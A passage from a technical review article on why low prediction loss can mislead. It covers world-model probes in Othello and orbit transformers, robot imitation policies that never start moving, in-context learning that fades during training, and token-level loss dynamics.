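Every model was worse at telling two boards apart when both boards allowed the same moves. The same was true of the lattice, where the three middle positions all allow a move in either direction and the models tended to treat them alike. As with the Manhattan intersections, next-move training does little to make a model distinguish states that share their legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to draw the Othello board, it often put tiles in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

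Other results suggest that the models encoded more information about the board than these scores indicate. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on three new questions, such as which player has more tiles. The transformer answered that question with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same design without Othello training. All five models outperformed their untrained counterparts on all three questions, although the transformer's R-IB was no higher than its untrained counterpart's.

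Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores did better on these questions, but their published figures show the opposite. The paper combines the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reports only the absolute value of its correlation with accuracy. Calculated from the results for all ten trained and untrained models, the correlation is about −0.48 for the question about who has more tiles and −0.96 for one about the edge squares. An extreme score for the untrained RNN accounts for much of these correlations. The figures don't support using the probe to predict how well a model will adapt to a useful task.

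Othello models also look better when tested with linear probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on an earlier Othello transformer classified each square as empty, held by the player to move or held by the opponent with about 99% accuracy. In chess models, however, Balogh and Jelasity found that the legal moves implied by the board a probe recovered often differed from those the model predicted.

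### A reply: Kepler or Newton, depending on the context length

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa's team set up its training. The paper identifies three missing inductive biases, all of which researchers can supply without giving the model the law of gravity.

They call the first spatial smoothness. Dividing each coordinate into 7,000 tokens hides which positions are close together, because every token starts with a random embedding. The model has to learn from data that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained transformer that Vafa's team had released, using a linear probe to predict each token's position from its embedding. The fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In the embeddings, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A model that cannot locate two bodies accurately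 will struggle to calculate the distance between them, which it needs to calculate the force.

In experiments with simple waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes positions less precise. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates, which contain the map from the start.

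Continuous coordinates create a problem with stability, the second bias. Small errors built up during a rollout until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the model learned to recover from small mistakes. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than tokens at every training set size they tried.

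Even then, the model did not learn Newton's law. It needed the third bias, temporal locality, which means that the next position depends only on the recent past. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Two positions are enough, but only if the model calculates something equivalent to the force. A model that can see 100 positions has an alternative, which is to fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

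Liu and colleagues trained models with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the quantities that each method would need. The table gives approximate R² values.

| Positions the model can see | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The change between these lengths was gradual. The models with longer contexts also made smaller errors in rollouts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between these models by prediction error would therefore pick the one that had learned Kepler's ellipses.

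### A limit of sequence prediction or of one set-up?

The reply shows that training a transformer only to predict the next position can produce an accurate internal representation of gravitational force, so the original failure cannot be a general limit of sequence prediction. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that two are enough to predict the next one under Newton's law. Someone studying an unknown system would not know which restriction to impose, and prediction error would rise even if they imposed the right one.

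Liu and colleagues also used a simpler set-up than the original. All their orbits had the same value of GM, so the model did not have to infer how strongly a star pulls. In the original data, stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the sun. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not the mass of its star, so a model with a context of two could not have predicted those orbits accurately. Their evidence for a Newtonian model comes from linear probes, and they did not alter the activations to check whether the model uses the force it represents.

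In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept tokens and a long context but changed other parts of the training. In one version, the model predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and also learned to predict how its representation of the planet would change at the next step. They then fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit and compared the predicted force directions with the true ones, scoring an exact match as 1 and a right angle as 0. The average score over 16 test cases rose from 0.34 with ordinary training to 0.54. That is still far from accurate, and the comparison used one training run of each model.

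This version had the best force directions of the nine that Christou and colleagues tested, but not the best orbit forecasts. A version that used the distances and relative motion between bodies, without the task of predicting its own representation, had less than half the forecasting error (0.063 square AU compared with 0.140), even though its force directions were worse.

### Does fine-tuning test what the model already knew?

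Vafa and colleagues designed their probe to measure how a model adapts to new tasks, since adaptation is the main use of a foundation model. Poor adaptation doesn't prove that the model lacked the relevant knowledge beforehand, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights and may destroy that knowledge.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the training range, they measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the true force.

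| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning also made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the neurons that changed most. In the deeper layers, activations became very different from the original ones (representation similarity, measured by CKA, was below 0.2). For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model predicted nearly the reverse of the true force.

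The comparison somewhat favored the linear probe, which learned from 10,000 trajectories like those in the original training data, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Internò and colleagues blame this narrow data for much of the damage. But it can't explain the failure on Vafa's force-strength test, where the fine-tuning data included stars of many masses.

The unchanged network did not contain a clean version of Newton's law either. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, well below the 0.999 for the model with a context of two. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's predictions found a term proportional to 1/r² and a leftover term made of sines. For Venus, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

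Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. Internò and colleagues also studied models that predict how a supernova develops. These models predicted poorly, and a linear probe could not recover the energy of the gas (its typical error was 140%). Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, apparently because the network learned about energy during the test.

Even a model that keeps its knowledge may not apply it to a new task. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, without giving it their coordinates. The model developed a recognisable world map in its activations. Park then fine-tuned copies of the model on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Copies that learned about the new cities from questions about angles could also answer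 the other kinds of question about them, but copies that learned from questions about distances could not, although they had started with the same map.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the other 440 values. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they did not apply it here.

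## Robot policies with low held-out error that never start moving

A robot's predictions are commands, and each one changes what its cameras show next. Held-out recordings cannot reproduce the effects of those commands because they show the results of a person's actions. In experiments on a small robot arm in 2026, the controller with the lowest held-out error hardly ever moved.

### Learning from demonstrations

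In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task by remote control, and a network called a policy learns to predict the person's commands from the robot's camera images and joint positions. The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, describe it as minimising the average of

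‖π(s) − a‖²

over all the recorded moments. Here s is what the robot observes, a is the demonstrator's action and π(s) is the policy's prediction.

Held-out error averages the policy's prediction error over new demonstrations, and it has the same weakness as teacher forcing. Even after a bad prediction, the next frame shows the arm where the demonstrator put it. In a rollout, also called closed-loop control, the policy has to continue from wherever its own commands have left the arm.

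Mandlekar and colleagues measured how much ignoring this lowers success rates on simulated robots, where rollouts are easy to run. They saved each policy at many points in training and ran each saved version 50 times. Choosing the version with the lowest held-out loss, or the last one, gave a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best version. This gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the best version was the one with the highest of many noisy scores.

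### The lowest error and the worst results

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran a similar comparison on a real robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars. The arm has to pick up a green ball, ignore two red ones and drop the green ball in a basket within 30 seconds. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, set 25 aside and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest.

The four kinds of policy all predict a short sequence of future commands. ACT is a transformer, and Diffusion Policy turns random numbers into commands by removing noise step by step. Both learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 are larger models that had already trained on data from other robots. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the results because Cowling trained it once on the original demonstrations and once on a version without the idle seconds at the start.

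In October 2026, Cowling's companion study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared the held-out scores of 82 trained policies with 930 rollouts. Since the policies' losses measure different things, the study also gave each policy an action error:

action error = average of |predicted position − demonstrated position|

The average covers every held-out frame, all six joints and all the steps the robot would carry out before predicting again. The unit is degrees for the arm joints.

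The table combines results from the two studies. In the last three columns, a value near −1 means that lower error went with higher success.

| Policy | Successes with 200 demonstrations | Rollouts in which the arm never started | Correlation of error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among policies with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
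| ACT | 35 of 40 | 0 of 300 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 29 of 40 | 0 of 200 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 12 of 30 | 15 of 150 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| SmolVLA | 15 of 40 | 94 of 200 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, original | 2 of 20 | 106 of 110 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

When Cowling ranked the five rows by held-out error and by success with 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation was +0.90. Rows with lower error tended to have lower success, and the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. Choosing the policy with the lowest held-out error would have meant picking Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations, which succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts across all five amounts of data.

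Part of this reversal comes from comparing errors over different prediction lengths. Errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, and the robot executes 100 steps of ACT's predictions at a time but only 24 of Diffusion Policy's, so ACT would tend to have a higher error even if it were equally good. Five policies are also too few to establish a general rule.

Within each row, where comparisons are fairer, lower error usually did go with higher success. But both improve with more demonstrations, and the number of demonstrations predicted success about as well as the error did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error didn't usefully predict which would do better. However, the robot tests were too noisy to detect small differences. Most policies had only ten rollouts, and when Cowling tested the same policy twice, the number of successes changed by two on average.

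### Equal errors, unequal success

SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared directly because the robot carries out 50 steps at a time with both. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost the same.

| | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out action error | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Rollouts in which the arm started | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Success among started rollouts | 71% | 73% |
| Success among all rollouts | 38% | 73% |

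The overall success rate is the product of two others:

P(success) = P(start) × P(success given a start)

SmolVLA starts moving in 52.5% of trials and succeeds in 71.4% of those, so its overall success rate is 37.5%. π0.5 starts moving in every trial and succeeds in 72.5%. The two policies are about equally good at the task once the arm is moving, as their errors suggest, and nearly all the difference in overall success comes from how often they start.

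Across all amounts of data, SmolVLA's held-out error was also more strongly correlated with success among started rollouts (−0.81) than with how often the arm started (−0.18). The first correlation may partly reflect the amount of data, since SmolVLA's success after starting rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200. Differences between seeds are harder to attribute to the amount of data. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, while their held-out errors differed by about 1%.

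### Why a motionless arm scores well

In the original demonstrations, the operator typically waits 2.8 seconds before moving. At 30 frames a second, that is 84 frames in which the arm is at rest and the correct command is to keep it there. The operator then starts moving, although nothing in the scene has changed.

A policy that has learned to hold still at the rest position will do so in a rollout. The next camera image then looks the same as the last, so the policy holds still again, and this can continue until time runs out. In the failed rollouts, the commands stayed close to the starting position, so the arm was following the policy's commands.

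Failing to start moving adds little to the error on held-out demonstrations. While the demonstrator waits to begin, holding still is the correct prediction unless the scored steps extend past the start of the motion. For Diffusion Policy, that happens in about 24 of the 514 frames in an average demonstration, and in most of those the arm has not moved far by the last predicted step. In every later frame, the demonstrator has already set the arm in motion, so a policy can predict the reach and the grasp accurately even if it would never get that far by itself.

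No weighting of the recorded frames could fully fix this, because no demonstration shows an arm that has waited too long and needs to start moving.

Cowling suggests that prediction length affects which policies freeze. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps, or 1.6 seconds, so for about the first 36 frames of a typical demonstration, its whole training target is to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which is longer than the typical wait, so most of its targets include some movement. This explanation fits SmolVLA, which predicts 50 steps and often froze, but not π0.5, which also predicts 50 steps and never froze.

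### Removing the idle seconds

Cowling tested the explanation by cutting the wait from every demonstration, which removed 17.4% of the frames, and retraining Diffusion Policy with the same settings. Across the four pairs of policies that *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* compares, successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts (5%) to 34 in 70 (49%).

The held-out scores got slightly worse, but this means little in itself because Cowling also trimmed the held-out demonstrations, which removed many frames where the correct action was simply to hold still. Even so, neither set of scores gave any reason to expect such an improvement on the robot.

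To rule out a change in the equipment, Cowling also trained a new policy on the original demonstrations and tested it alongside the policies trained on trimmed demonstrations. It failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts. However, two more policies trained on the original demonstrations, with weights averaged over the course of training, started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts without averaging. Cowling tested the two groups on different days, so the averaging may not be the reason. Held-out error differed by at most 1.5% within each pair.

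Lighting also affected whether the robot started moving. Cowling tested it in dimmer light than when the demonstrations were recorded. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2, and SmolVLA started in 36 instead of 32. Held-out demonstrations filmed in the same light as the training data cannot reveal this effect.

All these results come from one task, one arm and one operator, so failure rates may be quite different elsewhere. But Cowling cites an earlier report of the same fault in OpenVLA, another robot model, which froze during tests until its developers removed near-zero actions from its training data.

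### The inertia problem and causal confusion

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) had already described a similar fault in self-driving cars, called the inertia problem. The policy received a camera image and the car's current speed. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stayed still at the next moment, for example while waiting at a red light. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and it often failed to set off again after stopping.

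Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a light and its computer records ten frames a second. This produces 300 frames of waiting for each moment of departure. A policy that always predicts "stay stopped" when the speed is zero is right on over 99% of these frames without using any information about the light.

Codevilla and colleagues measured the share of trips in simulated towns that failed because the car stayed still for at least the last eight seconds. The share grew as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours, because more driving of the same kind only strengthened the association between being stopped and staying stopped. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image improved the success rate, but some cars still got stuck.

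de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. Their example is a camera that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. On recorded drives this works, because the human driver has already pressed the brake. When the policy is driving, nobody presses the brake first, so the light stays off and the car does not stop.

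Giving a policy more information can lower its held-out loss but make it perform worse. In the game Pong, de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. The policy trained on these images had a lower held-out loss than one trained on the ordinary images, but scored fewer points when it played.

They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which compared two policies with and without a record of the car's past positions:

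| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction score (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the better held-out score had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the version of this problem in which a policy that receives recent observations learns to repeat the previous action.

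One remedy is to identify which inputs cause the expert's actions. For example, switching the brake light on and off would not change the expert's driving, so the light is not a cause. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then used a limited number of rollouts or questions to the expert to find the subset that worked. Another remedy, DAgger, repeatedly asks the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls DAgger general but resource-intensive, and notes that nobody has shown that the less intensive fixes for one version of the problem work on another.

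### A rising loss while the actions improve

Held-out loss can also rise while a policy is improving. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* scored ten checkpoints from each of 70 training runs. For Diffusion Policy on the original demonstrations, held-out loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its value at the first checkpoint. For SmolVLA, it at least doubled. Over the same period, the error in these policies' commands stayed about level when they were trained on few demonstrations and fell when they were trained on many. With 200 demonstrations, it fell by 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

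The two measures differ because the loss does not score the finished commands. In each training step, Diffusion Policy adds a random amount of noise to a demonstrated sequence of commands and trains the network to predict that noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over all noise levels. To control the robot, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a usable sequence of commands.

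After long training on a small set of demonstrations, the network pulls any noisy action sequence strongly towards one it has memorised. When the ball is in a new place, none of the memorised sequences is correct, so many of the single predictions are wrong and the loss rises. But as training continues, the full denoising process ends with a memorised sequence that suits the new situation increasingly well. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at its first saved version, a tenth of the way through.

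Only the final versions ran on the real arm, so these results do not show whether success improved along with the action error. Cowling cites a 2024 experiment by Barannikov in which Diffusion Policy's held-out loss rose while its success in simulation improved. For ACT, whose loss directly measures errors in its commands, loss and action error showed the same pattern.

### Better held-out data and better-chosen frames

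Developers would like a score that does not require a robot, because rollouts take time and can be dangerous. One approach is to add situations to the held-out data that a good demonstrator would avoid. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving models and compared their steering errors with their success in a simulated town. Among the half of the results with the lowest steering error, the correlation between error and success had an absolute value of only 0.39 when the held-out images came from a forward-facing camera on a well-driven car. Adding disturbances to the steering raised it to 0.54. Adding cameras that faced 30 degrees to either side, so that the car seemed to be pointing off course, raised it to 0.77.

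They also examined two models with similar average errors. One crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The first made a large steering error during a turn, which was enough to cause a crash but too brief to raise the average much.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, address this kind of dilution by scoring only the moments that decide whether the task succeeds. When a robot moves a bottle, most of the recording shows it carrying the bottle through the air, where many paths are equally good. A policy can differ widely from the demonstrator there and still succeed. The grasp is short and needs precision. The method is a form of per-subset loss, like the ones that isolate recall in language models, and it works in three steps:

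1. An AI agent watches each held-out video and marks the critical intervals, such as grasping, inserting or lining up an object.
2. The policy predicts commands for those intervals, using the same smoothing of overlapping predictions that it would use on the robot.
3. The computer compares the predictions with the demonstration, allowing for small differences in timing, and takes the median squared error.

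Huang and colleagues tested 27 policies on 49 tasks in simulation. The new score had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error over whole demonstrations. Restricting the ordinary error to critical intervals, without the other adjustments, gave −0.78. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best, while the policy with the lowest new score was the best.

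The difference was largest among five policies trained on different amounts of data. Ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, so policies with lower error tended to perform worse. The new score had a correlation of −0.70 with success.

Results on a real robot were more mixed, and each correlation came from only four policies. The new score ranked the policies perfectly on pouring water, both in new surroundings and with new objects. On unplugging a plug in new surroundings, both scores had a correlation of +0.40, when it should have been negative. Different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations for that task, so a policy could score worse just for moving in a different style. The method also penalises valid ways of doing the task that the demonstrator did not use, and it is less suitable for long tasks that need planning or memory.

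The new score would probably not detect an arm that never starts moving. It would exclude the idle frames on which holding still is correct, but the remaining frames show an arm already close to the object. A policy that could grasp well but never left its rest position could still score well.

### A test for starting

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* proposes testing for this fault by checking each policy's behaviour instead of averaging the loss in another way. The test would show the policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, when the arm is at rest, and check whether its predicted commands would move the arm within the first second. It would have to ignore the demonstrator's recorded actions in those frames, because the demonstrator is often waiting.

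Cowling had not yet run this test when the study appeared. The test's value depends on whether the policies that pass it are the ones that start on the real arm. It might also miss policies that freeze only in a dim room, because its frames come from recordings made in brighter light. Finding those policies would still require rollouts in the room where the robot will work. Cowling recommends reporting how often the arm fails to start in such rollouts and how often it succeeds once it has started.

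## Skills that appear or vanish while total loss falls smoothly

The robot policies that froze had never reliably learned to start moving. A model can also learn a skill and then lose it with further training, while its loss keeps falling. The best-studied example is in-context learning, the ability to work out a new task from examples in the input without changing the network's weights.

### In-context learning that fades

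In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images, followed by a ninth whose label the transformer had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

The network could therefore find the matching character in the input and copy its label, or remember the label from earlier training. Both methods give the right answer and can lower the loss, so a lower loss does not show which one the network uses.

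To test whether the trained network could learn labels from context rather than recall them from training, Singh and his colleagues showed it four images each of two characters, with one character labelled 0 and the other 1 at random. Remembered labels don't help with this task, and guessing scores 50%. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before this skill peaked. Singh and his colleagues continued for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the new labels rose, peaked and then declined until the skill disappeared, while the loss kept falling. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore have lost the skill.

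The falling loss was training loss, but the network saw at most 1.6 billion of more than 10²⁷ possible sequences, so nearly every sequence was new when the network was scored on it. Held-out sequences made from the same images would have given almost the same result, because the network could use remembered labels there too.

It is less clear why the network switches to memory when copying already works. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches two images perfectly, so copying leaves a little uncertainty about the label. Raising the probability of the right label from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss from 0.010 to 0.001 nats without changing any answers. Over a long training run, this small advantage could favour memory.

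Deeper networks lost the skill too. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and making some characters moderately more common than others delayed it. L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, worked best. When the penalty was set well, in-context learning lasted to the end of the run and the network's memory for labels faded instead, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising labels does. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again.

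### What replaces it

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer with only two labelled images per input. Suppose that in training, character A always has label 24, B has 25 and C has 26. In every test in the table, the model must predict the label of A.

| Labelled images in the input | Answer | What the network needs |
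|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | The pairing shown in the input |
| B = 25, C = 26 | 24 | The remembered label alone |
| B = 24, C = 26 | 24 | The remembered label, which also appears in the input |
| A = 25, B = 24 | 25 or 24 | 25 means it relied on the input, 24 on memory |

By the end of training, the network scored 98.7% on the third test but barely above chance on the second. It had learned which label belonged to A, but could produce that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the input. The researchers call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The strategy coexisted with in-context learning from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and over that period the network's answers on the fourth test shifted from 25 to 24.

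The two strategies share the second layer, whose attention heads copy a label from the input to the output. During in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can find the label next to a matching image. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, and the second layer picks the label that went with the query in training. Replacing the second layer with its final version hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints from after the initial learning phase, and freezing the first layer stopped the switch between strategies.

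The slower strategy also helps the faster one develop. A new network stalled for a long time on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on the original data.

A small mathematical model captures this mixture of help and rivalry:

L = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁, the error of in-context learning, depends on three lists of numbers, a, b and c. E₂, the error of the hybrid strategy, depends on d, b and c. The shared lists b and c stand for the second layer, while a and d stand for the two competing uses of the first layer. In the simulation, a has 20 numbers and d has 160, so a is learned first. In-context learning cannot remove a small error, μ, and the last term penalises keeping both strategies, so a shrinks back to zero as d develops.

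In-context learning would last if μ were 0. To approximate this in a real network, the researchers made the matching image in the input identical to the query, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one, which supports the idea that imperfect matching causes the decline.

### Fading without competing circuits

But competition between circuits may not be necessary. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found the same rise and fall in models where training adjusts only how a fixed set of features is combined, so no new circuits can form.

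In their task, each input contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule y = β·x plus noise, and the model must predict y for a new x. Training uses a limited number of rules, β₁ to β_T. The predictor with the lowest possible loss on those rules averages their predictions, giving rule t a weight of

wₜ = exp( −(1/2ε²) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − βₜ·xᵢ)² )

where ε² is the variance of the noise. Rules that fit the pairs badly get almost no weight. If the pairs follow a rule that was not in training, this predictor still picks the training rules that fit best, and its answer is wrong. A model with the general skill would estimate β from the pairs themselves.

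Turnbull and Simon show that the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one. Their models first learn the average of the training rules, then a term based on Σ yᵢxᵢ, which approximates β for any rule, old or new. With more data, they add complicated terms that pull the estimate towards the nearest training rule. Error on new inputs from the training rules falls throughout, while error on new rules falls and then rises. The misleading score here is an ordinary held-out loss, measured on new inputs from the training rules.

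The theory also predicts which features of the training rules a model uses to memorise them. The researchers tested this in 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 rules. When they chose rules whose kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) cancelled the first memorising term, the transformers were still solving new rules at the end of training. Transformers trained on ordinary random rules began to memorise much earlier.

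### Evidence from language models

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) looked for a skill that fades during training in MultiBERTs, a set of language models with published checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's activations. They then tested the probe on sentences such as "The dog is happy", with random embeddings in place of "dog" and "happy", so that only a word's position could reveal its type. The probe's accuracy on these sentences rose early in the language model's training and fell to chance by the end.

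When real words appeared in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog", the models increasingly relied on the word itself and ignored its position. Anand and colleagues also found that the skill with random embeddings faded in Pythia-1.4B, a model that generates text. However, random embeddings may resemble real ones less as training proceeds, which could explain part of the decline.

A related effect occurs when developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) gave models text that contradicted what the models had learned earlier. During fine-tuning, the models' reliance on the text rose and then fell, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. This happened in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models with three sets of instruction data. They attribute the fall to training examples in which the text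 agrees with what the model has already learned, so the model can answer from memory alone. General measures other than loss, such as benchmark scores, can therefore also improve while a skill declines.

In-context learning does not always fade. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked whether OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, could retrieve the label that a prompt had assigned to a category. The skill appeared by 630 billion training tokens and was only slightly weaker at 3.9 trillion. Ordinary text contains many different words, most of them rare, and the same conditions slowed or delayed the decline in the character experiments.

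### Jumps in the loss on single tokens

All these tests require someone to suspect that a particular skill has changed, but the loss on individual tokens can reveal changes that nobody was looking for. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five 124-million-parameter language models with different seeds and data orders. They saved 222 checkpoints of each model and recorded the loss on each of one million tokens of unseen text.

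The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often jumped up or down. The jumps tended to recur across the five models. Typically, a token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to those of 99.93% of other tokens, so chance and the order of the data cannot explain most of the pattern. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model must reach a certain state before it can learn some things.

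Some tokens became harder to predict and then easier again. Of 269 tokens that the models eventually predicted very well after large increases in loss, 92% had a sudden increase of more than 2.5 bits. A rise in one token's loss does not necessarily mean that the model has got worse. Early in training, for example, a model gives common words a fair probability everywhere. Once it learns some grammar, it gives them a lower probability in unusual places, so their loss there rises even though its predictions are better overall.

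Gains and losses on different tokens can also cancel out on a large scale. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied why a language model's loss falls quickly at first and then abruptly slows. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i between two checkpoints, their measure of cancellation is

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

If the loss falls by 0.5 nats on each of two tokens and rises by 0.4 nats on each of two others, the net change is 0.2 nats out of a total movement of 1.8, so D = 0.89. At D = 1, the decreases and increases cancel completely. The researchers call this zero-sum learning.

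The change in average loss equals the average size of the token changes multiplied by 1 − D, where D is the fraction that cancels out. During the slowdown, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in average loss therefore shrank 15-fold, from 0.375 to 0.025. Smaller token changes account for a factor of 1.5 and increased cancellation for a factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues attribute the cancellation to conflicting gradients, where an adjustment that helps one token harms another. Average loss can therefore stay almost flat while what a model predicts well changes substantially, although many of those changes may be fluctuations unrelated to any skill.

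### Finding breakthroughs without naming the skill

A sudden improvement can also be hidden in the average loss because other improvements happen at different times. Suppose a model suddenly learns each of 100 skills at different points in training, and each skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on a different 1% of tokens. Each skill then lowers the average loss by only 0.01 nats, so the 100 drops spread over training look like a steady decline.

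One way to find these skills is to record a loss curve for every held-out token and use an algorithm to group curves with similar shapes. Researchers then look for what the tokens in each group have in common. Unlike measuring the loss on recall tokens, this method does not require researchers to choose the tokens in advance.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) tried this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, using a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the model has to predict four digits, two of which depend on a carry from the column to the right. Grouping the loss curves largely separated the digits by position but did not isolate carrying, since even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one. A single token may need several skills, and its loss curve combines them.

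Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), also splits each token's loss by direction in parameter space. A network with nine million parameters is a point in a space with nine million dimensions, and training moves the point. A direction is a particular combination of changes to the parameters. The method has four steps:

1. At intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen. The addition experiment used 50 directions.
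2. For each token and direction, estimate how much of the change in loss between checkpoints came from movement in that direction.
3. Add up these changes over time, which gives each token a separate curve for every direction. Drop directions in which the average loss rose, and for each remaining direction drop the tokens whose loss rose.
4. Group the curves for each direction separately and examine what the members of each group share.

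The main part of the estimate in step 2 is

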